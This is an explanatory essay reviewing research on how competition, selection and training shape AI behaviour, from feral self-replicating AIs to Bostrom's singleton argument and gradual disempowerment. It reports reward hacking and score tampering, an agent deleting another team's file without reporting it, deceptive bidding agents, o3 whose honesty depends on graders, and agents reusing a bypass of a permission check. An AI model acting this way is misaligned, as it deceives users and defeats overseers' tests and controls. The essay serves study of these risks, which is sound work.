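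Boudry mentions that humans wiped out several species of large animals in the late Pleistocene, an important exception to his rule about extinction. He thinks the comparison fails because those animals had no intelligent allies, whereas people would have domesticated AIs on their side. His optimism therefore depends on the domesticated AIs being loyal and at least roughly as capable as the feral ones.

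Escaped AIs would probably start with some of the traits people had given them. One of Boudry's readers noted that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of research on feral animals and plants, says that domestication can reduce an organism's ability to thrive in the wild, but that feral populations still establish themselves. Docility might give people time to respond, but selection would reduce it if docile AIs were easier to catch.

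### How much caution does the danger justify?

Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle of the 1992 Rio Declaration, an international agreement on the environment. Under this principle, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Some experts consider the collapse of human society possible, so Müller and colleagues conclude that people should prepare for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion.

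Boudry objects that people applying the principle tend to count the dangers of a new technology and overlook the harm of doing without it. He says that fear of nuclear power led to tens of thousands of early deaths from air pollution, and that governments caused deaths by suspending the AstraZeneca vaccine over blood clots, which COVID caused far more often than the vaccine did. He is more sympathetic to a narrower principle limited to catastrophic and irreversible harms, but doubts that technical AI experts are the best judges of whether machines will develop goals of their own.

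The Rio wording leaves room for costs by specifying "cost-effective measures". The rule that people should act on the worst possible outcome goes further, and it provides no clear guidance if delay could also end in catastrophe. Supporters of rapid AI development could use it to argue for haste by pointing to a pandemic that only advanced AI might stop.

Boudry also disagrees with Müller and colleagues about how near the danger is. They had asked in PNAS whether AI was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment". Boudry replied that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage that had evolved in the wild for hundreds of millions of years, whereas people have controlled AI throughout its history. Müller and colleagues answered that they had meant that people knew how such viruses could reach humans and could have regulated those routes more strictly. Boudry doubts that anyone knew all the routes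 in advance, and expects feral AIs to be just as hard to foresee.

Both sides still agree that blind evolution among self-copying AIs is dangerous, and that such AIs could do harm without superhuman intelligence or any conscious aim. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, and thinks some will probably be released eventually, by accident or by a malicious person. He differs from Müller and colleagues mainly in thinking that present methods are not bringing AI close to that point, and that people could live with the result.

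### Does competition reward good behaviour?

Boudry says companies, customers and regulators push AI towards obedience and helpfulness. When a model misbehaves, its developer retrains it. He cites the writer Will Rinehart, who argues that competition to release new models has also given companies strong reasons to align them better, and that newer models score higher on alignment tests.

The best recent evidence on how much AIs differ comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched on 1 December 2026. It measures reward hacking, in which an agent gets credit for a task by cheating. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and runs each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, crossing a forbidden boundary and reaching a goal in a way that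 defeats its purpose. One agent, asked to free up space in shared file storage, deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
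| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Gray Swan tested 20 models, and models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, InternetUA reports.

In these results, the worst model cheated almost 80 times as often as the best. Some of the most capable models on sale cheated least, which counts against a simple version of the claim that more capable AIs are harder to control. Rates also varied among models from the same developer, with Google's ranging from 8.0 to 62.8 per cent.

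The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a compatible conclusion in July. It tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on cybersecurity tasks and treated the cheating rates it found as lower limits, because its automatic monitor could miss some cases. The rates ranged from 7.8 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4, according to a Chinese news report by 茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告*. AISI thought cheating depended largely on how developers trained a model, not on its ability alone. It also found that models didn't always admit to cheating when asked, and that reading their written reasoning didn't reveal every case. A low score may mean that a model rarely cheats or that it cheats in ways the test misses.

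Neither set of results shows whether the market favours honest AIs. Testing that with the Price equation would require data on whether cheating less causes models to gain users or leave more successors. Suppose two AIs each have half the market, and one cheats on 1 per cent of tasks while the other cheats on 60 per cent. Cheating then affects 30.5 per cent of all work. If the more honest AI won 80 per cent of the market, that figure would fall to 12.8 per cent. If the other AI won 80 per cent because it was cheaper, the figure would rise to 48.2 per cent. Gray Swan's scores for the two models would be the same in both cases.

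Buyers have also had little chance to select for honesty. Most public information on the safety of AI models comes from the developers' own tests, so customers could not easily compare cheating rates before the tracker appeared. If the rankings now affect sales, competition may start to reward honesty, as Boudry describes. The same competition would also reward models that cheat only in situations Gray Swan doesn't test, although the company keeps its test questions private to make this harder.

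Retraining could lower cheating rates even if buyers never noticed, but the rates show no clear trend across the three OpenAI models AISI tested. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1 per cent of tests, GPT-5.5 in 11.4 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6 per cent, and differences this small could be due to chance. The much lower figures for GPT-6.2 come from a different test, so they don't show how much OpenAI's models improved.

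Cheating can also spread without selection or retraining. Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection weakens when traits pass between lineages, but traits that spread this way can still be harmful. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat. When the record showed that the cheat had succeeded, 94 per cent copied it, and 34 per cent cheated even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat.

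Agents also carried the habit over to new work. On a problem with no record of earlier attempts, 70 per cent of agents that had seen a successful cheat cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. A developer who removes a cheating agent may leave the cheat behind in every agent that saw its work, whereas a dog breeder can remove a trait by not breeding the dogs that carry it.

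## What have experiments with competing AIs found?

The cheating in Vaid's experiments spread because agents imitated their teammates. Other researchers have built populations in which unsuccessful programs disappear and successful ones multiply. The best-known early example is Tierra, a digital world that the ecologist Thomas Ray started in 1990. He wrote a program of 80 instructions that only copied itself. Its copies filled the computer's memory, random errors altered some of them, and the system deleted old programs to make room. Parasites that Ray hadn't designed soon evolved. They had only 45 instructions and had lost the code for copying, so they ran their neighbours' code instead. Resistant programs evolved next, followed by programs that exploited the parasites.

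Unlike Tierra's programs, which had no goals, AI agents built on language models do useful work. They are also easier to vary, because their instructions are in plain English and usually still work after a thorough rewrite.

### A market with bankruptcies

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) gave 20 agents arithmetic problems. All ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before each task. In each round, every agent got the same problem, which was to multiply two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtract one product from the other. Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong.

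The researchers set up two markets. One fined agents 500 units for each wrong answer. The other had no fines but charged agents one unit for every token they wrote. (Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write.) An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt and left the population. The researchers then picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had the model rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation" for a newcomer. They ran each market ten times, for 25 rounds each time.

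| Condition | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round | Founding agents with descendants at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for errors | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 5.1 of 20 |
| Charge per token | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.3 of 20 |
| Neutral, with no payments | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 6.7 of 20 |

With fines, an agent with accuracy *a* earns an average of 100 − 500(1 − *a*) units a round, so it needs 80 per cent accuracy to break even. At the starting accuracy of 37 per cent, it loses 215 units a round and goes bankrupt in about five rounds. Under the charge per token, an agent breaks even at 100 tokens. The average agent still wrote 160 tokens in the last round and lost 60 units, so longer runs would have led to more bankruptcies.

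The prompts that survived under fines included "Double-check your calculations", while those that survived under the charge per token included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the ten runs with a token charge, every agent in the final population descended from a single founder.

### Selection or biased copying?

Accuracy could also have changed without selection. A model that rewrites a prompt may tend to add advice about working carefully, and accuracy would then rise even if careful agents had no advantage. Pilgrim and colleagues ran the neutral condition to measure this effect. In that condition, agents neither earned nor paid anything, and in each round the researchers replaced two randomly chosen agents with altered copies of other randomly chosen agents.

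Accuracy still rose by 29 percentage points in the neutral condition. This rise was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests, but ten runs are too few to rule out a real bias. Up to half of the 57-point rise in the market with fines could therefore have come from the rewriting. Selection probably still contributed, because final accuracy was significantly higher with fines than in the neutral condition. The increase in tokens was not significantly larger with fines, so Pilgrim and colleagues don't attribute it to selection.

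The collapse in the other market is stronger evidence because the charge per token made answers shorter and less accurate, even though any bias in the rewriting seems to have favoured longer and more accurate ones.

### Correlated traits

Accuracy collapsed in the token market because the market penalized using tokens, and accuracy depended on using them. Nothing in the market rewarded wrong answers. The researchers had switched off the model's extended thinking, so an agent could work through a sum only by writing out the steps, which used tokens. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and tokens was 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect match. It was 0.78 in the neutral condition alone, so it came from the model and not from selection.

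Biologists call such characteristics correlated traits. They share a cause, so selection on one also changes the other. In the token market, accurate agents wrote more, went bankrupt sooner and therefore left fewer copies, so the Price equation's covariance between accuracy and number of copies was negative.

This didn't require any agent to have a motive. The agents had no information about the payment rule or the possibility of bankruptcy, received no feedback, and had no memory of earlier rounds. The model that rewrote the prompts had no information about the market either. Hendrycks would call the result selfish, since the agents prospered while giving people useless answers. But anyone checking one of the agents for bad aims would have found an assistant following an instruction to be brief.

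Developers could have predicted this correlation, because models are well known to do better at mathematics when they write out their reasoning. Other correlations are harder to predict. Pilgrim and colleagues mention earlier work in which models trained to write insecure code began to misbehave in unrelated ways.

### Customers who could not refuse

The experiment's main limit is its payment rule. A wrong answer earned 100 units, the same as a right one, and no customer could reject it, demand a refund or go to another agent. The collapse is therefore evidence about work that nobody checks. Pilgrim and colleagues accept that poor agents are less likely to succeed where people check the work, but point out that in some fields people can't or don't check it.

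Refusing to pay for wrong answers might not have been enough, though. Take the final averages from the two markets. A careful agent writes 443 tokens and is right 94 per cent of the time, while a terse one writes 160 and is right 10 per cent of the time. If customers paid R units for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, and tokens still cost one unit each, the careful agent would do better only if:

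0.94R − 443 > 0.10R − 160, or R > 337

At the experiment's price of 100 units, careful agents would still have gone bankrupt sooner. To prevent this, customers would have had to both check the answers and pay enough to cover the cost of good work.

The experiment used one model and one kind of task, and its agents never traded or talked to one another. The researchers used a pilot to choose the population size, the number of rounds and the instruction for rewriting prompts. They set the rules and made all the copies, so this was a breeder scenario. The experiment shows that selection among language-model agents can produce a harmful trait that nobody asked for, but not how often real markets would produce one.

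### Agents that can see one another's record

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) reports an earlier experiment in which selection had a more encouraging result in some runs. Twelve agents played a game in pairs. One member of each pair, the donor, could give away any share of its resources, and the other received twice that amount. If everyone gives, everyone gains, but each agent does better by keeping its resources while others give. No two agents met twice, so a donor could not expect repayment from the same partner.

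Donors could see how much their partner had given in the previous round, and how generous that partner's own earlier partner had been, going back up to three rounds. After 12 rounds, the richer half of the population survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own versions. This continued for ten generations, with five runs for each of three models.

Agents started each game with 10 units. If they had all given everything every time, they would have finished with an average of 30,720. Cooperation took hold in three of the five runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It declined in all five with GPT-4o, while several runs with Gemini 1.5 Flash improved and then collapsed. Small differences at the start may have greatly affected the outcome. In the three successful Claude runs, first-generation agents gave away an average of 50 to 54 per cent of their resources, compared with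 44 and 47 per cent in the two failed runs.

These models are now two years old, so their ranking is weak evidence about current ones. The more lasting result is that the same competitive rules made some populations generous and others mean. When donors could see only one round of past behaviour, cooperation grew less with Claude and not at all with Gemini.

Vallinder and Hughes also let donors punish recipients by giving up some of their own resources to destroy twice as much of the recipient's. Claude agents did this in 0.06 per cent of encounters and ended up with more resources on average than when they could not punish. Gemini agents did it in 14 per cent and ended up with much less. Punishment meant to enforce good behaviour can therefore do harm if agents use it too freely.

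The study had no neutral condition, so its main result is open to doubt. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Some of the change may therefore have come from how each model rewrites advice, as in the neutral runs of Pilgrim and colleagues. There is also some sign of selection. In six generations of Claude's best run, survivors were more generous than the agents they outlasted. This happened in only two generations of GPT-4o's best run.

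All the agents in a run used the same model, so the results don't show whether generous Claude agents would survive among less generous rivals. Cooperation between AIs also may not benefit people. For example, agents that set prices for rival firms could cooperate by keeping prices high.

### An agent that rewrites its own instructions

In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents become more dishonest as they try to win contracts. They wrote 50 scenarios in which two agents bid for a client's work. Each agent had a private profile of its real skills, costs and limits. GPT-4o played both the client, who saw only what the bidders said, and an auditor, who compared their statements with the profiles. After a session, an agent reviewed it and rewrote its own instructions.

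Six models took part. The table gives results for four of them when the instructions didn't mention deception.

| Model | Contracts won, before and after rewriting | Sessions with at least one falsehood | Turns containing a falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6% to 48% | 94% to 98% | 64% to 78% |
| Qwen3-Max | 8% to 44% | 88% to 94% | 52% to 68% |
| Grok 4 | 10% to 40% | 86% to 90% | 36% to 48% |
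| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% to 20% | 84% to 92% | 40% to 60% |

Deception increased in every case, but it was already very common before the agents rewrote their instructions. The share of contracts won rose much more sharply. Some of that rise may have come from other improvements in the bids, and the experiment can't separate their effect from that of deception. It also has no comparison in which agents rewrite their instructions without trying to win, so it can't show that competition caused the increase in deception.

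Ying and colleagues call deception "an evolutionarily stable strategy", which in biology means one that no rare alternative can displace once it is common. Testing this claim requires a population in which rare honest agents could spread. In their experiment, each agent rewrote itself once, and nobody removed losers or copied winners. The experiment shows how individual agents adapt, which could produce variants for selection to act on, but it doesn't show that deception would last.

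In another version, the researchers told agents to favour honesty when rewriting their instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro then won every contract and made false claims in only about 40 per cent of its turns. However, it made more than five distinct false claims per session, compared with about 3.7 without this guidance. Ying and colleagues interpret the increase as the extra rhetorical effort that honesty requires, but by their own definition the figure counts deceptive claims, so the agents were still often dishonest.

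They also tried strategies developed in one scenario on nine new ones. Qwen agents guided towards deception won all nine, while those guided towards honesty won 67 per cent, or six. This suggests that deceptive strategies transfer to new scenarios more easily than honest ones. But the client never received the work it paid for, so the experiment measured the gains from lying without much of what a liar could lose. A real client might discover after a month that the contractor couldn't do the job, and might then warn others.

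In their private reflections, bidding agents without guidance often explicitly chose to deceive, and Gemini did so in 80 per cent of turns. Agents in the arithmetic market did not intend to deceive, so a test for intent would detect the dishonest bidders but not the useless calculators.

### Training on what an audience prefers

Developers can also train a model directly on the outputs that win. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two versions. A simulated audience of 20 characters, all played by GPT-4o mini, chose between them, and the researchers trained the model on the winner. In a variant, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

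The models won more often after training, and their outputs contained more harmful material in nine of ten comparisons. The most striking increase was in disinformation on social media, which rose by 188.6 per cent. That is a relative increase, so its size is easier to judge alongside the actual rates from the version that used the audience's comments.

| Harmful content | Qwen, before and after | Llama, before and after |
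|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% to 1.3% | 2.3% to 2.6% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.7% to 29.9% | 23.0% to 25.0% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7% to 7.2% | 5.1% to 6.4% |
| Encouragement of harmful behaviour in posts | 1.6% to 1.9% | 1.0% to 1.4% |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.7% to 4.8% | 7.8% to 5.5% |

Most of these increases are small, although a small percentage of a billion messages is still a large number. Llama's posts became more popular while containing less disinformation, so becoming more popular doesn't always require more falsehood. The abstract makes the trade-off look clearer than it was by pairing a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing that came from a different training method.

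People somewhat shared the simulated audience's taste. When shown pairs of product descriptions, they preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 cases. The drift occurred even though El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful throughout. They mainly compared the trained models with untrained ones. Training another copy on randomly chosen messages would have shown how much of the change came from the audience's choices, as the neutral condition did in the arithmetic market.

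### Selection inside training

Reinforcement learning involves a kind of selection even when a model has no rivals. The model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. Different behaviours compete within one model, so no agent has to die or reproduce.

*Physics of RL*, an essay on this process, sorts a model's attempts into those that seek reward and those that don't. *Physics of RL* compares the resulting mathematics to replicator dynamics, the standard description of how competing variants spread. In its simplest form, if p is the share of attempts with some trait and d is their advantage in score, then:

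rate of change in p = p(1 − p) × d

A trait present in 1 per cent of attempts spreads about 25 times more slowly than one present in half of them, given the same advantage. A new trait can therefore stay rare through much of a training run and then become common quickly.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether OpenAI's o3 acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards, even when its users or developers want something else. Asking the model would not settle this, and it might distrust anything the researchers put in the prompt, so they changed its beliefs by training it on invented news articles, academic papers and textbooks.

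One copy of the model learned that graders reward a certain coding style and that another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite style. A second copy learned the reverse. The grader gap is the difference in how often the two copies use the style. For example, if the copy that learned graders reward the style uses it 80 per cent of the time and the other uses it 30 per cent of the time, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour.

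The researchers applied this test to versions of o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. The gap tended to grow as training went on. It stayed near zero when they set two other authorities against each other, with no grader involved, so it is unlikely that the model had just become more obedient in general.

The same thing happened with honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish its task. In another, it faced penalties unless it falsified reports for a regulator. An early version behaved much the same whatever it thought graders rewarded, but a late version's honesty depended heavily on what it thought they rewarded. Such a model could pass a safety test because it expected a reward for honesty, then behave differently when it thought nobody was grading.

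Højmark and colleagues checked their measure on models whose habits they already knew. Other researchers had trained one of these, an open-weight model, to cheat for reward. It had a gap of 86 points on one coding style, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A model that cheated less thoroughly showed a much smaller change.

The gap was seen to grow in only one training run, and the result may not be general. In December, vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was one person's course project on a different model, so it doesn't refute the result for o3, but it suggests that reinforcement learning alone may not be enough to produce reward-seeking.

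A theory of which traits different kinds of training favour would help explain such differences. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. Most arguments about these pressures have been qualitative, and measurements would give researchers a common way to test them. If developers knew which pressure was spreading a harmful trait, they could change that part of the training instead of only correcting the behaviour afterwards.

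### Shortcuts that later versions inherit

A system that improves itself can pass on unsafe behaviour without competing against other systems. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, illustrate this with two coding agents that both find a way round a permission check. One uses it once and keeps no record, while the other saves it as a reusable skill, gets a high score for finishing the task, and uses the skill again in later work. Developers then train a new model on records of that work, and it learns the shortcut too.

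The danger can grow when a system turns experience into general advice. A shortcut may have been harmless on a test machine, but the saved skill may not mention that it was used on one. Deleting the skill won't undo what models have already learned from it.

Suppose, for illustration, that each skill a system saves has a 1 per cent chance of containing an unsafe shortcut. A library of 200 skills then has an 87 per cent chance of containing at least one. If a security check catches nine in ten unsafe skills before the system saves them, the chance falls to 18 per cent. Gong and colleagues recommend checking skills before they are saved, because an evaluator that scores only finished tasks will keep accepting shortcuts that help to finish them. They also warn that the same fault in several descendants doesn't prove inheritance, since each could have learned it separately. Investigators therefore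 need records of where each skill came from.

Only the first three studies in this table had selection between agents, and only one of those tested language models against a neutral condition.

| Type of change | Study | What determined which behaviour lasted | Check for other causes | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection between agents | Tierra | Competition for memory and processor time | Mutations were random | Parasites evolved without a designer |
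| Selection between agents | Pilgrim and colleagues | Bankruptcy, and copying of profitable agents | Neutral condition with random replacement | Accuracy reached 94% with fines and fell to 10% with a charge per token |
| Selection between agents | Vallinder and Hughes | Survival of the richer half | No neutral condition | Cooperation grew in three of five Claude runs and declined with GPT-4o |
| Adaptation by one agent | Ying and colleagues | The agent's own review of a bidding session | No rewriting without competition | More contracts won, and more falsehoods from a high starting level |
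| Training | El and Zou | A simulated audience's choices | Comparison with the untrained model | Harmful content rose in nine of ten comparisons, mostly by small amounts |
| Training | Højmark and colleagues | Scores during reinforcement learning | Tests with no grader involved | Later versions of o3 sided more with the grader |

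## Would one controlling power be safer than many competing AIs?

Pilgrim and colleagues set the rules of their market, so they could make their agents accurate or useless by changing what it paid for. Nobody sets the rules for competition in the world as a whole, but Bostrom (2004) argued in *The Future of Human Evolution* that someone may have to. He concluded that if competition would otherwise destroy what people value, only a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, could prevent it.

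### Why Bostrom doesn't trust evolution

Bostrom argues against what he calls the Panglossian view, that people can trust evolution to keep producing good things because it has already produced minds, language and science.

One objection is that past progress may have been luck. Suppose life died out on 999 of every 1,000 planets before intelligent life evolved. Intelligent beings on the remaining planets would look back on an unbroken record of success, just as people on Earth do, so the record can't show that success was likely. The other objection is that a good trend can end even if it was inevitable up to now.

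Bostrom's first scenario begins with uploading, scanning a human brain in enough detail to run the mind on a computer. Uploaded people can copy themselves, and later they can also separate parts of their minds and trade them. One upload hands over arithmetic to a specialist module that does it better, then language, and finally personal decisions. Others keep all their abilities and lose business to those who outsource them. The resulting economy could be more intelligent and richer than any before it, yet contain nobody who is conscious. Bostrom fears this outcome because nobody would be there to enjoy the wealth. He doesn't mind machines replacing biological humans, since he thinks a mind on silicon can matter as much as one made of neurons.

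This scenario depends on how minds work most efficiently. If a mind's language part has to fit its mathematics part closely, the most efficient unit may be about as complex as a person. Bostrom accepts that this is possible but sees no strong reason to count on it.

In his second scenario, everyone stays conscious but works without pause at dull tasks. Humour, love, sport and art helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but they may not help whoever competes in the future.

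Bostrom argues that people don't live like this now partly because their desires don't fit modern conditions. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to every sperm bank that accepted him, but few men do. Human reproduction is also slow, whereas uploads could multiply in days. Suppose their population doubled every week while the economy doubled every year, far faster than any modern economy has grown. After ten weeks there would be 1,024 times as many uploads but only 14 per cent more wealth, so average income would have fallen by a factor of about 900, which no welfare programme could offset.

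Some enjoyable activities might survive as a way of showing off. Only a healthy peacock can grow an extravagant tail, and a good poem likewise shows that its writer is talented. Bostrom doubts that showing off would be enough to preserve these activities. Many such displays attract mates, which uploads wouldn't need, and an auditor who could inspect a mind directly would give better proof of its quality than a poem. Some displays are also worthless in themselves, such as the ceremonies at which Kwakiutl chiefs destroyed their own wealth to outdo one another.

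Bostrom calls agents that keep consciousness and enjoyment "eudaemonic". Rivals could outcompete them in two senses. The rivals might take everything the eudaemonic agents own, causing them to die out. Or the eudaemonic agents might keep all they have, and even grow richer, while their share of the world's wealth shrinks towards zero. Bostrom calls the second outcome a disaster too, because the rivals would use space and matter that could have supported worthwhile lives. Someone who cares mainly about people now alive has much less reason to mind that outcome.

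### Changing what succeeds

Error-correcting codes could make copying almost perfect, but harmful variants could still appear when minds learn, gain new abilities or combine with others. Preventing all such change would require a ban on experiment, and Bostrom thinks a society with such a ban would not be worth having. Harmful variants also exist already, since some people alive today would gladly give up leisure to multiply faster.

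The alternative is to change which variants succeed. Laws and customs already help determine who prospers, and in the earlier example an audit determined whether deceptive agents spread. Bostrom would rather tax outsourcing than ban it, because it is often useful and a tax would let it continue where it brings the largest gains. He would also subsidize eudaemonic minds.

Suppose the wealth of agents that outsource grows by 5 per cent a year and that of eudaemonic agents by 2 per cent. To hold the eudaemonic share of all wealth at x, a government has to tax the outsourcers' wealth each year at a rate of:

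tax = (5% − 2%) × x

and give the money to the eudaemonic agents. If x is one half, the tax is 1.5 per cent, and both groups then grow by 3.5 per cent a year.

People who value eudaemonic lives could also pay for them without any tax, but Bostrom doubts this would work. More productive rivals might steal from these supporters or get laws passed in their own favour, and the supporters' values or their children's might drift. Each supporter might also leave it to others to pay for a future they all want.

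A tax puts a power at a disadvantage when its rival doesn't impose one. In the next table, two blocs start with equal wealth. One uses the tax to protect its eudaemonic agents, while the other consists entirely of outsourcers and grows by 5 per cent a year.

| Share of its own wealth that the taxing bloc protects | Its yearly growth | Its share of the two blocs' wealth after 100 years | After 500 years |
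|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.7% | 43% | 19% |
| 50% | 3.5% | 19% | less than 0.1% |

Bostrom thinks only a singleton, a single controlling power, could control evolution. If one of several competing powers protects eudaemonic agents at the expense of output, it falls behind those that don't, so selection acts on the powers themselves. It may even drop its protections early because it expects to fall behind. A singleton can accept lower output because it has no outside rivals.

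The example also limits the argument, because the bloc that protects half its wealth still grows 31 times richer over a century. Its rival has outcompeted it only in Bostrom's second sense, unless the rival uses its greater wealth to conquer it. How much people need a singleton therefore depends on how easily a richer power can attack a poorer one.

Bostrom suggests that eudaemonic agents might survive such a war if they joined the winning side and if advanced minds could commit permanently to an alliance. But the winning alliance would then be a singleton, and he would rather reach one without fighting.

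A singleton could be a machine, but it could also be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance of leading powers or a moral code that everyone followed and enforced. Today's agreements between states fall far short of any of these. A singleton could also leave most of life alone and tolerate non-eudaemonic agents that were harmless or useful. Bostrom doesn't claim that anyone should set one up now, and he sees no strong reason to believe either that competition will end badly by default or that it won't.

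### Losing control without a hostile AI

Bostrom's first scenario requires uploading, which nobody can do yet. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues described a nearer route that doesn't require any AI to be hostile, or selfish in Hendrycks's sense. They start by observing that economies and states have served people partly because companies needed workers and governments needed taxpayers and soldiers.

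As AIs get better and cheaper at each job, every employer, official and publisher has a reason to use them in place of people. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to represent its citizens, according to *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. The state could also use AI to influence what citizens think, making it harder for them to organise. Losses in one area would deepen losses in another. People without wages would have less political influence, and a government that ignored them would have less reason to protect their incomes.

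Kulveit and colleagues argue that giving each AI the right aims would not be enough to prevent this. An AI can do exactly what its owner wants by replacing the owner's staff, and competitors then have to replace theirs. David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, discussed this race to the bottom in an interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could end in human extinction, because people need a lot of resources to live well. They add that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop it.

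*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a response, disputes the economics. People who lost their wages could still own companies and receive the profits from AI labour. If AIs earned money of their own, people could tax it. For example, if AIs earned 90 per cent of all income, a 50 per cent tax on it would leave people with 55 per cent of the total.

This is a good reply to the claim that people as a whole must become poor. It does little for those who own nothing, because they would depend on tax-funded payments from a government that, on Kulveit and colleagues' account, no longer has a reason to listen to them. The response's author agrees that economic power would become highly concentrated, but mainly objects that the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would keep control unless their AIs had the wrong aims. These people would have truthful AI advisers to warn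 them and would be few enough to reach a deal. The author guesses that all humans losing power despite well-aligned AIs is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad. People are often selfish and incompetent, so a well-aligned AI might protect their interests better than they do. And because the handover would be gradual, people could use AI to help them respond to problems as they appear.

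The author then builds a stronger version of the argument, in which about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs compete. AIs that sometimes pursue aims of their own, without seeking power, give their users an advantage, and people come to believe that this behavior is harmless or even good. Those who disagree start fewer AI companies, so their share of the economy shrinks. Competition therefore selects among human beliefs as well as AIs. Even a warning from a truthful AI may not help, because fewer and fewer people want to hear it.

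Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that society would slide into this without meaningful opposition. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process, even though people interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight over it. Jedlička thinks the expectation of very advanced AI could alone cause a sudden break in society, which he calls a social singularity.

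New technology has often met organised resistance, which supports his point. But people resist most effectively when they can withhold something others need, such as their labour, and they would be losing that leverage. An upheaval could also leave a small group in charge. If the critics are right, competition might leave some humans in power but could still produce something close to a singleton whose rules most people never chose.

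### From fearing competition to building a dominant AI

Anyone who accepts Bostrom's argument but thinks governments are too slow to act on it can use it to argue for building a dominant AI quickly. They could reason that competition among AIs will end badly, that only a singleton can stop it, and that a superintelligence could become one before governments agree on anything. Their fear of AI would then be a reason to build a more powerful one. Good's wish in 1962 for a single machine under the United Nations was an early version of this view.

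The added steps are weaker than the argument they rest on. The machine would have to protect what people value, and its makers might have only one chance to get this right. Millidge (2026) says in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* that a world with one dominant AI requires perfect alignment on the first attempt.

More than one group may reason this way. Suppose two countries are each building such a machine. Each gives its own machine an 80 per cent chance of turning out well, or 90 per cent after another year of safety work. Each gives the other's machine only 40 per cent, or 50 per cent after the extra year. If both rush or both wait, they are equally likely to finish first. If only one rushes, that one finishes first. The table shows the chance of a good outcome as one of the countries sees it.

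| | The other country rushes | The other country waits |
|---|---|---|
| It rushes | 60% | 80% |
| It waits | 40% | 70% |

Because the two countries distrust each other, each does better by rushing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that both wait. If each thought the other's machine was as safe as its own, waiting would never be worse than rushing, and would be better if the other also waited. The belief that a singleton is inevitable makes distrust a stronger reason to rush, because coming second would mean living permanently under the other side's machine.

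### What could go wrong with a single power

The main danger, as Bostrom himself says, is that an oppressive regime could become global and permanent. Foreign enemies, revolts and the deaths of rulers have ended many past tyrannies. A singleton has no foreign enemies, and a ruler with AI soldiers and officials would need few people's cooperation. Property wouldn't protect people either, since in Millidge's view ownership would mean nothing under a singleton.

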